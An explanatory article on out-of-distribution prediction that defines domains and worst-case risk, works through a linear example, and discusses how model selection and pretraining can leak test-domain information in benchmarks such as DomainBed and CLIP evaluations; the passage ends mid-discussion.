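# Out-of-distribution prediction as worst-case risk over unseen test domains

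## What is out-of-distribution prediction, and what is a domain?

Out-of-distribution prediction is the task of training a model on data from some sources and using it on data from sources absent from the training set. For example, a company might train a classifier on scans from five hospitals and install it in a sixth, where the scanner is a different make and the patients are older. Ordinary statistical learning theory gives good guarantees for new patients at the first five hospitals, but none for patients at the sixth without further assumptions.

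Researchers also call the problem domain generalisation. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces its first formal statement to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, who wanted software that sorts the cells in a patient's blood sample by type. A classifier trained on data from past patients did not generalise to new ones because blood data differ from person to person, and collecting data to retune it for each new patient was impractical.

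### Loss, risk and the usual assumption

Supervised learning uses pairs of an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as the name of the animal in it. A predictor f guesses the label of each input, and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the guess is. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f is its expected loss, meaning the average over the whole probability distribution that generates the pairs, not just over the pairs collected. Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the probability of a mistake.

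Nobody can compute the risk directly, because the distribution is unknown. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the standard way around this. It assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), with inputs drawn from one fixed distribution P(x) and labels from one fixed conditional distribution P(y|x). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then uses the average loss on the training examples in place of the unknown risk and chooses the predictor that minimises it. Least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM.

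The law of large numbers ensures that the average loss of a single predictor, fixed in advance, approaches its risk as the number of examples grows. But ERM picks its predictor after looking at the data, and among many candidates a few will have low training loss by luck. ERM therefore needs the gap between average training loss and risk to shrink for all the candidates at once. Vapnik calls this uniform convergence and stresses that it is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to approach the lowest risk available as the data grow. How fast the gap closes depends on the number of examples relative to the richness of the class of predictors, which theorists measure by the VC dimension. The resulting bounds hold for any distribution, which is a large part of their appeal, but the distribution must be the same in training and in use.

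### Domains

A domain, which many papers call an environment, is a joint probability distribution of inputs and labels. Write P^e(X, Y) for the domain with index e. The distribution fixes which inputs are common, which labels are common, and how the two go together, so a change in any of these makes a new domain. Each domain has its own risk,

R^e(f) = 𝔼[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)],

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value and the pair (X^e, Y^e) follows P^e. The training domains, E_tr, are the ones from which the learner has data. The test domains, E_ts, are the ones on which the predictor will be judged, and none of them belongs to E_tr. Both sets sit inside E_all, the whole family of domains that one considers possible.

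In practice, whoever collects the data decides what separates one domain from another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give locations, times, measuring conditions and outside interventions as examples. Zhou and colleagues list a medical data set of about 456,000 images with five domains, one per hospital, and a data set of spoken commands with 1,888 domains, one per speaker.

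Machine learning practitioners often hide domains by shuffling their data. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as an example. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the compilers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling brings the i.i.d. assumption closer to the truth, but it discards information about what stays the same from writer to writer, which a learner would need to handle a new writer.

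Ignoring domains can lead to a large loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for pictures of people, trained on one standard image collection, reached 99.6% accuracy on that collection and 11.8% on another.

### Cows, camels and backgrounds

The field's standard example is a thought experiment, described by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows are in green pasture and most camels are in desert. The network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

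*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) includes real photographs of cows that an image-recognition system identified in a pasture but missed on a beach. Its main data come from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one place, so every location has its own nearly constant background. Classifiers made errors on 19.06% of images from locations used in training and 41.04% of images from new locations.

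Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training domains, say two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Suppose also that each domain has as many camels as cows, that camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and that the remaining cows are on sand and the remaining camels are on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" then has a risk of 0.2 in the first domain and 0.1 in the second, or 0.15 on the pooled data. In a third country, where only 10% of cows are on grass and 10% of camels are on sand, the rule has a risk of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

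Background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between domains. Of the photographs that show grass, 80% show a cow in the first country, 90% in the second and 10% in the third. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in all three countries. Formally, a feature Φ(X) is invariant when the expected label given its value, 𝔼[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h], is the same in every domain where the value h occurs. A predictor built on such features is an invariant predictor. Invariance alone does not make a feature useful. For example, a rule that always answers "cow" is stable across these three countries but is wrong half the time in each.

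Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, acknowledges that if shape identifies the animal perfectly, ERM would rely on shape rather than background given unlimited and sufficiently varied data from even one domain. In the cow example, the learner relies on the background because the data are finite and the network has more parameters than there are training examples.

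Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a set of coloured digits and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time. They could then make colour predict the label better than shape in the training domains but poorly in the test domain. More data from the same training domains would not help, because using colour lowers the training risk.

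Training on very large image collections has not removed the problem either. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that link images to text, on Waterbirds, a benchmark that places water birds and land birds against both water and land backgrounds. Without training on the benchmark, CLIP classified 74.5% of the images correctly on average but only 51.3% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. With two classes, about 51% is close to guessing. Zaazou and Thomas raised the worst-group figure above 90% by first training the models to give an object the same representation against many random backgrounds. This method requires knowing beforehand which feature is spurious, which is easy with the backgrounds in bird images but much harder with, say, the traces that a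 particular scanner leaves in a medical image.

### How domains can differ

A joint distribution can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the usual names for differences between domains refer to these factors. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed definitions for these names in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), after finding that researchers used the same name for different kinds of shift and several names for the same kind.

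In covariate shift, the inputs change while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on data from one social media platform and testing on data from another. In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be rarer in the new population but cause the same symptoms. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Two newspapers in different towns may receive the same articles but classify different ones as local news.

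These categories can overlap. Suppose that a sign appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. If half the population is sick, a person with the sign has an 80% chance of being sick. If only a tenth is sick, Bayes' rule puts the chance at about 31%. The change in label frequencies alone changes P(Y|X), so a predictor tuned to the first population will raise too many false alarms in the second.

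The shift in the cow photographs is also hard to name. If X is the whole photograph, the move to the beach is a covariate shift, since a cow on sand is still a cow, but if X is only the background, P(Y|X) changes drastically. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the definitions depend on whether the inputs cause the label, as in detecting credit card fraud, or the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. If the animal causes the picture, the move is a concept shift by their definition, because cows are as common as before but pictures of them look different. So it is usually more informative to state which conditional distribution stays fixed, and given which features, than to name the shift.

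Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors of the split change at once, but they were comparing one training distribution with one test distribution. With several training domains, the learner also has evidence of which relations have already changed.

### Two neighbouring problems

Domain adaptation differs from out-of-distribution prediction in what data the learner may see. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines adaptation as the setting where the learner has samples from the test domain during training, typically without labels, and domain generalisation as the setting where it has none. In the hospital example, adaptation means that the sixth hospital provides some of its own undiagnosed scans before training ends. The learner can estimate P(X) at the new hospital from these scans, but not P(Y|X). The scans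 can therefore help greatly with covariate shift but not with pure concept shift, in which P(X) does not change. Guo and colleagues keep the test domain out of both training and validation, which is the strict form of the out-of-distribution setting. Zhou and colleagues describe test-time training, in which a model updates on a single test input or a small batch while in use, as blurring the boundary between adaptation and generalisation.

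Out-of-distribution detection has a different aim from prediction. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car whose vision system was trained on sunny scenes. The prediction problem is to still label a car as "car" when it appears in snow. If the system sees a deer, which belongs to none of the classes it knows, it should decline to answer, and recognizing such cases is the detection problem. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that some detection methods also flag familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, on the grounds that predictions there are unreliable, though most work concerns new classes. At the sixth hospital, a predictor has to give a diagnosis even for a strange scan that a detector could pass to a radiologist.

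### What the goal leaves open

The goal of predicting well on unseen domains is too broad unless we specify which domains count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the point that low risk in the training domains does not always imply low risk on a new distribution. For any predictor that distinguishes cows from camels well, we can construct a domain with the two labels swapped, where it will do terribly. Before comparing methods, we have to decide whether E_ts includes such a domain.

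Even when E_ts is fixed, a predictor has one risk per domain, and there is no obvious way to rank predictors by several numbers. Suppose one predictor has risks of 0.05 and 0.45 in two test domains, and another has 0.30 in both. The first is better on average (0.25 against 0.30), but the second is better in its worst domain (0.30 against 0.45). Zhou and colleagues find both criteria in common use, and much of the theory adopts the worst case, the supremum of R^e(f) over E_ts. "Predict well on unseen domains" is not yet a mathematical goal, because it specifies neither which criterion to use nor which domains count.

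## What does the worst-case objective say?

Guo and colleagues write the goal of out-of-distribution prediction as an optimisation problem. The predictor they want is

f* = arg min_f sup_{e ∈ E_ts} R^e(f).

R^e(f) is the risk of the predictor f in a single test domain e. For a fixed f, the supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of its risks across the test domains exceeds. This is the predictor's worst-case risk, and because it is a single number, we can use it to rank any two predictors. The arg min is the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk in some class, such as linear functions or neural networks of a given design.

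The formula does not include the training domains, of which Guo and colleagues require at least two. These domains determine what the learner can know about the problem, but the objective would be the same if the learner had no data.

### A linear example

Arjovsky gives an example that is small enough to solve by hand. Three equations generate the data in every domain:

- X1 = a standard normal variable
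- Y = X1 + U
- X2 = βY + V

U and V are independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Domains differ only in the number β, so each value of β is a domain. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 a risk factor that contributes to it, and X2 the reading of an instrument that responds to it with gain β. At a gain of 10, X2/10 equals Y plus noise of variance 0.01, so it predicts Y far better than X1 does, whose error has variance 1. But the best way to use the reading depends on the gain, which is unknown in a new domain.

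Take the squared loss and a linear predictor f = aX1 + bX2. Substituting β(X1 + U) + V for X2 gives the error

Y − f = (1 − a − bβ)X1 + (1 − bβ)U − bV.

Since X1, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected square of the error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

R = (1 − a − bβ)² + (1 − bβ)² + b².

The training domains are β = 10 and β = 20. With unlimited data split equally between them, pooled ERM minimises the average of the two risks. For a given b, the best a is 1 − 15b, where 15 is the mean of the two gains. Substituting this into the average gives 276b² − 30b + 1, which is smallest at b = 5/92, or about 0.054. Then a is 17/92, or about 0.185, so the ERM predictor relies mostly on the instrument. The table compares its risks with those of three other predictors.

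| Predictor | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 0 | β = −200 | Supremum over all real β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM, 0.185X1 + 0.054X2 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 1.67 | 277.4 | infinite |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best linear predictor for β = −200 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 0.000025 | infinite |

ERM easily beats X1 in both training domains, and it still beats X1 for every β between about 3.8 and 29.6. Outside that range, X1 is better. At β = −200, where the instrument responds strongly in the opposite direction, ERM does over a hundred times worse than always guessing 0.

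Now let β be any real number. The risk formula contains the term 2b²β², so if b is not zero, the risk grows without limit as β moves away from zero. If b is zero, the risk is (1 − a)² + 1 in every domain. Arjovsky states that X1 is the only linear predictor with finite worst-case risk. Strictly, every multiple aX1 has finite worst-case risk, and X1 has the lowest, at 1.

Nonlinear predictors cannot achieve a worst-case risk below 1 either. At β = 0 the instrument's reading is pure noise, so the best guess of Y is X1, whose error is U, and every predictor has a risk of at least 1. Some nonlinear predictors use X2 and still have a finite worst-case risk (for example, X1 + sin(X2), because the sine is bounded), but they all do worse than X1 at β = 0.

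### The learner moves first

The order of "min" and "sup" in the formula means that the learner first commits to a predictor f, and an adversary who knows f then picks the test domain where f has the highest risk.

The order makes a large difference. Suppose that the only test domains are β = 30 and β = −30. If the learner knew which one was coming, it could use the best linear predictor for that β, which has a risk of 1/(β² + 1), here about 0.0011. When the learner has to move first, it cannot get below 1. To see this, average the risk formula over the two domains:

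½R(30) + ½R(−30) = (1 − a)² + 1 + 1801b².

This is at least 1 for any a and b, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average. Only X1 achieves exactly 1.

The gap between 0.0011 and 1 shows how much a learner could gain from knowing the domain, and therefore how much domain adaptation could help here. The covariance of X1 and X2 equals β, so a learner that knew the three equations could estimate β from unlabelled test inputs and then choose its predictor.

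The game comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), an experimenter chooses a decision rule and "Nature" chooses the true distribution of the data. Wald conceded that we can hardly say Nature wishes to maximise the experimenter's risk, but argued that since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did. The argument is weaker when the experimenter knows something about which distributions are likely, and minimising average risk over domains then becomes a serious alternative to minimising worst-case risk.

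In Wald's version, neither player sees the other's choice, and Nature may randomise, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between β = 30 and β = −30. By the calculation above, a learner that knows about the coin but not how it landed still cannot get an expected risk below 1. So Nature does no worse by moving first, as long as it can hide the outcome. Wald calls such a distribution over Nature's choices "least favorable" and proves that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule (one that minimises the worst-case risk) also minimises the average risk under that distribution.

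ERM and the worst-case objective can therefore both amount to minimising a weighted average of risks. ERM weights the training domains, while the minimax learner weights the test domains that are hardest for a single predictor to handle together. In the example, equal weights on 10 and 20 give a predictor that relies on the instrument, and equal weights on 30 and −30 give the predictor X1.

Since the adversary always picks the worst domain, the objective depends only on the risk there. Arjovsky points out that it may not separate two predictors that do equally well in the hardest domains when one of them is worse in an easy one. For example, a predictor with risks of 0.10 and 0.30 in two domains ties with one that has 0.30 in both, although the first is preferable. In Wald's theory, the second predictor is inadmissible, meaning that some other rule is at least as good under every distribution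 and better under at least one. X1 is admissible when β = 0 is among the possible domains, because no other predictor matches it there.

A domain can also be the worst because its labels are noisy. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest domain can dominate the maximum when the loss is squared error. One remedy they study is to replace risk with regret, which is the risk of f in a domain minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the class achieves there. A domain then doesn't count as the worst merely because every predictor does badly there. But a predictor with low regret may still make intolerably large errors in a hospital with noisy labels.

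### Why a supremum and not a maximum

A maximum has to be the risk in some test domain, but an infinite set of test domains may not contain a worst one. Suppose the test domains are all values of β strictly between 10 and 20. The risk of the ERM predictor rises towards 0.285 as β falls towards 10, but β = 10 is a training domain and so is not in the test set. For any test domain, there is another slightly closer to 10 where ERM does worse. The risks therefore have no maximum, but their least upper bound is 0.285.

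The best predictor can also have a worst-case regret that no single domain attains. The regret of X1 at gain β is 1 − 1/(β² + 1), which is below 1 in every domain but approaches 1 as |β| grows. The worst-case regret over all real β is therefore 1.

When E_ts is finite, the supremum and the maximum are the same. They also agree when the risk varies continuously with β and the set of gains is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Wald assumed a general form of compactness in an early version of his theory. A 1949 paper by Wald, also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, removes the assumption for discrete data and weakens it for continuous data. Wald points out there that even the class of all normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because the mean can be arbitrarily large. He thought that applied work could often restrict the parameters to a bounded,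 closed set, so the assumption might not be much of a limitation in practice.

The arg min is also well defined only if some predictor achieves the lowest worst-case risk rather than only approaching it. The 1949 paper proves that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions, but its theorems concern Wald's decision problem and do not automatically cover other settings, such as neural networks of a fixed size.

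In practice, authors use "maximum" and "supremum" loosely. Wald's 1950 book describes minimax rules as minimising the "maximum" risk but writes "Sup" in the formula. Arjovsky and colleagues write "max" over an infinite family of domains. This is harmless if the reader does not assume that a worst domain exists.

### From Wald to the present formula

Wald developed the idea over about a decade. According to MacTutor's biography, *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper already defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. By his own account, he recognised the connection with game theory in a 1945 paper, which Arjovsky credits for the worst-case measure of out-of-distribution performance.

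In Wald's problem, the experimenter observes data from the same unknown distribution that determines the loss. If Nature has chosen β = −200, the experimenter sees samples with β = −200 and can adjust. In out-of-distribution prediction, the learner sees samples from β = 10 and β = 20, but a different distribution determines the loss. The min–sup formula still applies, but the learner no longer has evidence about Nature's choice.

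Robust optimisation uses the same formula for problems with uncertain inputs. Freni and colleagues cite 1998 work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski as an early source of its statistical branch, distributionally robust optimisation. This branch involves choosing model parameters to minimise the supremum of the expected loss over an "uncertainty set" of distributions. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution.

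Because the neighbourhood is built around the training distribution, robust optimisation provides an objective that can be computed as well as a goal. Arjovsky distinguishes distributional robustness, which is the goal, from robust optimisation, which is a method designed to reach it, though not necessarily the best one. A predictor can have a low worst-case risk over the training domains and a very high one over the test domains. In the linear example, the ERM predictor's worst training risk is 0.285, against 1 for the predictor X1, but X1 is still the better choice for β = −200.

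Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this objective to the study of invariant predictors in 2019, writing it as the maximum of R^e(f) over E_all. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) wrote it as an arg min of a supremum over E_all. Guo and colleagues cite that paper for their formula but take the supremum over E_ts.

### Which domains the supremum covers

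Replacing E_all with E_ts sometimes makes no difference to the worst-case risk. For example, if the test domains are all real β except 10 and 20, adding those two back doesn't change any predictor's worst-case risk, because the risk is continuous in β and there are test domains arbitrarily close to 10 and 20.

When the test set is small, the choice between E_ts and E_all can change which predictor is best. Suppose that β = −200 is the only test domain. Under the formula with E_ts, the best linear predictor is the one in the last row of the table, which relies almost entirely on the instrument, with the sign reversed, and has a risk of 0.000025. Under the formula with E_all, the supremum covers 10, 20 and −200, and the best linear predictor is X1, with a worst-case risk of 1. The argument is the same as for 30 and −30. With weights of 20/21 on β = 10 and 1/21 on β = −200, the weighted mean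 of β is zero, and the weighted average of the risks is at least 1 for every linear predictor. The same argument applies to any set that includes both a positive and a negative gain.

Taken literally, the E_ts version permits a predictor that fails in every domain the learner has seen. This is reasonable for a company leaving its old hospitals for a new one, but not for a company adding a sixth hospital to the five it already serves. The E_all version is closer to what the second company wants. In either case, no learner could find the sign-reversed predictor from the training data, so the formula's optimum may be unattainable even when it is well defined.

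The size of E_all is a separate choice. Arjovsky and colleagues include every possible experimental condition, observable or hypothetical, and suggest that one could even consider environments where "we switch off the Sun". But they still restrict the set in their linear example, which differs from the one used here, by keeping the noise in Y within a finite range. Without that limit, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, and the objective could not rank them.

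Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if the target set is small enough that a changing feature always remains strongly correlated with the label, a predictor should use that feature. They set such "weak" problems aside because they are interested in the link with causal discovery. The linear example is also weak if β can only be between 5 and 25. ERM then has a lower risk than X1 in every domain, so giving up the instrument would be a mistake.

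Wald treated the class of possible distributions as a given, to be supplied by whoever states the decision problem. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) call this class of feasible test distributions a "robustness set" and compare how different fields choose it. Distributionally robust optimisation uses a neighbourhood of the training distribution. Work with several training domains often uses all mixtures of them. Causality-oriented work assumes that some parts of the data-generating process stay fixed while others shift, and the set contains every distribution that can result.

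The same predictor can have a very different worst-case risk under these choices. If the test domains are mixtures of the two training domains, the ERM predictor's risk is at most 0.285, because its risk in a mixture is a weighted average of 0.285 and 0.084. If instead the equations for X1 and Y stay fixed and β can take any value from −20 to 20, ERM's worst-case risk is about 8.0, and X1 is the best predictor.

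In this example, if the radius ρ is large enough for the neighbourhood to include the reversed instrument, the neighbourhood also includes distributions in which the risk factor protects against the disease, and X1 is no longer a safe choice. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, in root mean square, the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving the pooled training data to β = −200 takes a distance of more than 250, mostly because the readings of X2 become so large, while reversing the relation between X1 and Y takes at most 2. The causal description avoids this problem because it allows an enormous change in one equation and none in the others.

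That protection requires the fixed equations to stay the same in every domain. Suppose we add domains in which Y = −X1 + U, the counterpart of swapping the labels "cow" and "camel". If β can still be any real number, a linear predictor must again have b = 0 to keep its worst-case risk finite. Its risk is then (1 − a)² + 1 in the original domains and (1 + a)² + 1 in the new ones. The larger of the two is smallest at a = 0, so the best linear predictor predicts 0 for every input and has a worst-case risk of 2.

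## Why must training and test domains be disjoint, and what breaks the separation?

Guo and colleagues require that the learner have data from more than one training domain, |E_tr| > 1, and that no training domain also be a test domain, E_tr ∩ E_ts = ∅.

A second training domain lets the learner see what changes. In the linear example, data from β = 10 alone would look the same whether every instrument had a gain of 10 or each hospital had its own gain. Adding data from β = 20 shows that the gain varies. Arjovsky also discusses problems with a single training domain, such as adversarial examples, in which an attacker slightly alters a model's inputs to make it fail. The learner then has to assume a limit on the size of the alterations, because it has no second domain to learn from.

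Requiring the training and test domains to be disjoint separates the problem from one that ERM already solves. If β = 10 is both a training domain and a test domain, the learner has labelled examples from the test distribution. The i.i.d. guarantees then apply, and a low risk at β = 10 shows little more than that the learner had enough data.

### The training domains inside E_all

Arjovsky and colleagues take the worst case over E_all, which includes the training domains. This is compatible with the disjointness condition if E_ts contains everything in E_all that is outside E_tr. The two worst cases are then related by

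sup_{e ∈ E_all} R^e(f) = max { max_{e ∈ E_tr} R^e(f), sup_{e ∈ E_ts} R^e(f) },

because a number is an upper bound for all the risks exactly when it is an upper bound for both groups.

With enough held-out examples from each training domain, the learner can estimate the training maximum as accurately as it likes, but the supremum over E_ts remains unknown. The training maximum is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case over E_all, and the bound can be very loose. For example, the ERM predictor's training maximum of 0.285 is a very loose bound when β can be any real number.

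Sometimes the worst case is in a training domain. If β = 15 is the only test domain, the ERM predictor's risk there is 0.037, so its worst-case risk over E_all is still 0.285, from the training domain β = 10.

### What disjointness does not guarantee

Two domains are distinct if their distributions differ at all. If a training domain has a gain of 10, testing on a domain with a gain of 10.001 satisfies the disjointness condition, but the ERM predictor's risk changes by less than 0.0001. An investigator would need about two million patients to estimate the gain with a standard error of half the difference between the two gains.

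Disjoint domains can also share all their inputs. The noise in the linear example is normally distributed, so every pair of values (X1, X2) can occur at every gain β. The input X1 = 0, X2 = 10 has the same probability density at β = 10 and β = −10, but the best guess of Y is 0.99 in the first domain and −0.99 in the second. So looking for unfamiliar inputs can't reliably show whether a domain is new.

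An unseen domain can also be easier than a seen one. The ERM predictor's risk at β = 15 is 0.037, lower than at either training gain, because pooling the training domains tunes the predictor to the middle of the range.

Removing the training domains from a continuous family usually does not change the worst-case risk, as when β = 10 and β = 20 are removed from the set of all real gains. But it can change the risk substantially in a finite family. For example, if the gains are 10, 15 and 20, removing 10 and 20 lowers the ERM predictor's worst-case risk from 0.285 to 0.037.

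Training and test domains can even share the same underlying examples. In Rotated MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so the test domain consists of training digits rotated by a new angle. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as leaking test data and divides the digits among the domains instead.

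Disjointness restricts what the learner may see before the test. It does not measure how hard the test is, which also depends on the model. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares a random split of photographs with a split that puts all photographs of an object in either the training set or the test set. Objects are not domains, but the same logic applies. Three pretrained networks scored 100% on the random split and lost 1.2 to 2.1 points on unseen objects, while a small network trained from scratch lost 15.4 points, falling from 96.9% to 81.4%.

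### Choosing a model with the test domain in view

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, are settings that the training procedure does not choose by itself. Practitioners usually choose them by comparing scores on held-out validation data. These data follow the test distribution in an i.i.d. problem but can't in out-of-distribution prediction, where the test domains are unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is then a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model". They want anyone who proposes an algorithm to specify a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

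Their software testbed, DomainBed, is best known for a comparison in which no algorithm clearly beat ERM, but it also offers three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** The researcher sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model that scores best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting of the hyperparameters, the researcher trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and scores the model on it. The setting with the best average score goes into a final model trained on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from one distribution over domains, and that average performance is the goal.
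- **Test-domain validation, or the "oracle".** The researcher scores each model on labelled examples from the test domain and keeps the best.

The linear example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose the only hyperparameter is whether the predictor may use the instrument. Training on both domains gives the ERM predictor if it may, and X1 if it may not.

| Selection rule | Validation risk with the instrument | Validation risk without it | Choice |
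|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 0.185 | 1 | ERM predictor |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 1.23 | 1 | X1 |
| Oracle, test domain β = −200 | 277.4 | 1 | X1 |
| Oracle, test domain β = 15 | 0.037 | 1 | ERM predictor |

The figure of 1.23 is the average of two held-out risks. A predictor fitted to β = 10 alone has a risk of 1.95 at β = 20, and one fitted to β = 20 alone has a risk of 0.50 at β = 10. Leave-one-domain-out validation rejects the instrument because the two training gains, 10 and 20, are far apart. With gains of 10 and 12, the held-out risks would be about 0.08 and 0.06, and the same rule would keep the instrument.

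Oracle selection picks the better predictor for each test domain because the researcher has seen labelled examples from that domain. This breaks the disjointness condition. Choosing hyperparameters is part of learning, so a domain that supplies labelled validation examples belongs to E_tr, even if those examples never enter the training loss. Oracle selection also reverses the order of the worst-case game, because the learner responds after the adversary has picked the domain. The two oracle rows would give reported risks of 1 and 0.037, but neither predictor achieves both.

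Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark, and they include it only with limits. They evaluate each algorithm on the test domain only 20 times, once for each random hyperparameter setting, and don't allow early stopping based on test scores. Without limits, a researcher could train on the test domain. But the limit of 20 settings can also make an oracle score too low, because they may not include a good one.

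The choice of selection rule can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which colour is a spurious feature, ERM scored 52.0% with training-domain validation, 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 58.5% with the oracle. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed to find invariant predictors, scored 51.8%, 36.3% and 70.2%. Comparing IRM's 70.2% with ERM's 52.0% would therefore mostly be a comparison of selection rules.

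ERM's average accuracy across all seven DomainBed datasets was 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under the same three rules. Leave-one-domain-out validation did worst here, unlike in the linear example. This may be because each validation model trains on one fewer domain, so the settings that suit it may not suit the final model.

Banning oracle selection does not fully prevent information about the test domains from influencing model selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers can use test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters in advance and then follow DomainBed's procedure exactly. To estimate how much this could improve results, they compared oracle selection with training-domain validation on two image collections with six domains each, training on three domains and testing on the other three.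 DomainNet's domains are styles such as photographs and sketches, and NICO++'s are contexts such as grass and water.

Choosing hyperparameters separately for each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points. These gains are far smaller than IRM's gains on Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test domain. Using the same hyperparameters for all three test domains shrank the gains by 35% to 79%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains. This is also closer to the worst-case objective, in which a single predictor is evaluated on every test domain.

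### Pretrained weights

Researchers usually build an image classifier by taking a network pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tuning it on their own data. By the definition of E_tr, the domains in that dataset are training domains too, whether or not the benchmark lists them.

Models are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled images. Most are photographs, which are also a test domain in many benchmarks. To find out how much test accuracy comes from ImageNet, Yu and colleagues compared linear probing, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network on the benchmark's training domains, with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on them. Fine-tuning should give higher test accuracy if most of that accuracy comes from the training domains.

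On PACS, a benchmark with four styles of picture, fine-tuning did much better than linear probing on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%), cartoons (80.4% against 53.8%) and paintings (86.1% against 71.8%). On photographs the two were about level, with linear probing at 97.7% and fine-tuning at 97.4%. On OfficeHome, another benchmark of styles, linear probing did better on average (67.9% against 65.5%). In most cases, linear probing did relatively better on domains that were statistically closer to ImageNet.

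This is good evidence that much of the accuracy on photograph-like domains comes from pretraining, but weaker evidence of leakage. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues in which fine-tuning does worse than linear probing under a strong shift because it distorts features that were already good. Such features could come from pretraining on other domains.

Their remedy is self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without category labels. With one such method, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. But the network still learns from photographs. If the test domain consists of similar photographs, the learner has in effect seen unlabelled inputs from the test domain, as in domain adaptation, and the strict condition still fails.

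Changing the starting weights also reordered the algorithms. Of the ten that Yu and colleagues compared, RSC rose from seventh place to second under both kinds of self-supervised pretraining, while Fishr fell from third to eighth under one and sixth under the other. SWAD stayed first throughout. They then ranked the algorithms using networks trained from scratch, which rules out leakage from pretraining. That ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under supervised pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with the rankings under the two self-supervised methods. Correlations based on ten algorithms are imprecise, so this is only modest support for their remedy.

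### What CLIP had already seen

CLIP was trained on images and captions from across the web, so its training data probably includes most of the styles that benchmarks use as test domains. It classifies sketches and paintings much better than older models trained on ImageNet, and many researchers have taken this as evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by retraining CLIP without such pictures. They distinguish sample contamination, in which the training set contains copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, in which it contains other images in the same style. An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of that study's filtered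 training set, more than ten million images, still consisted of "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

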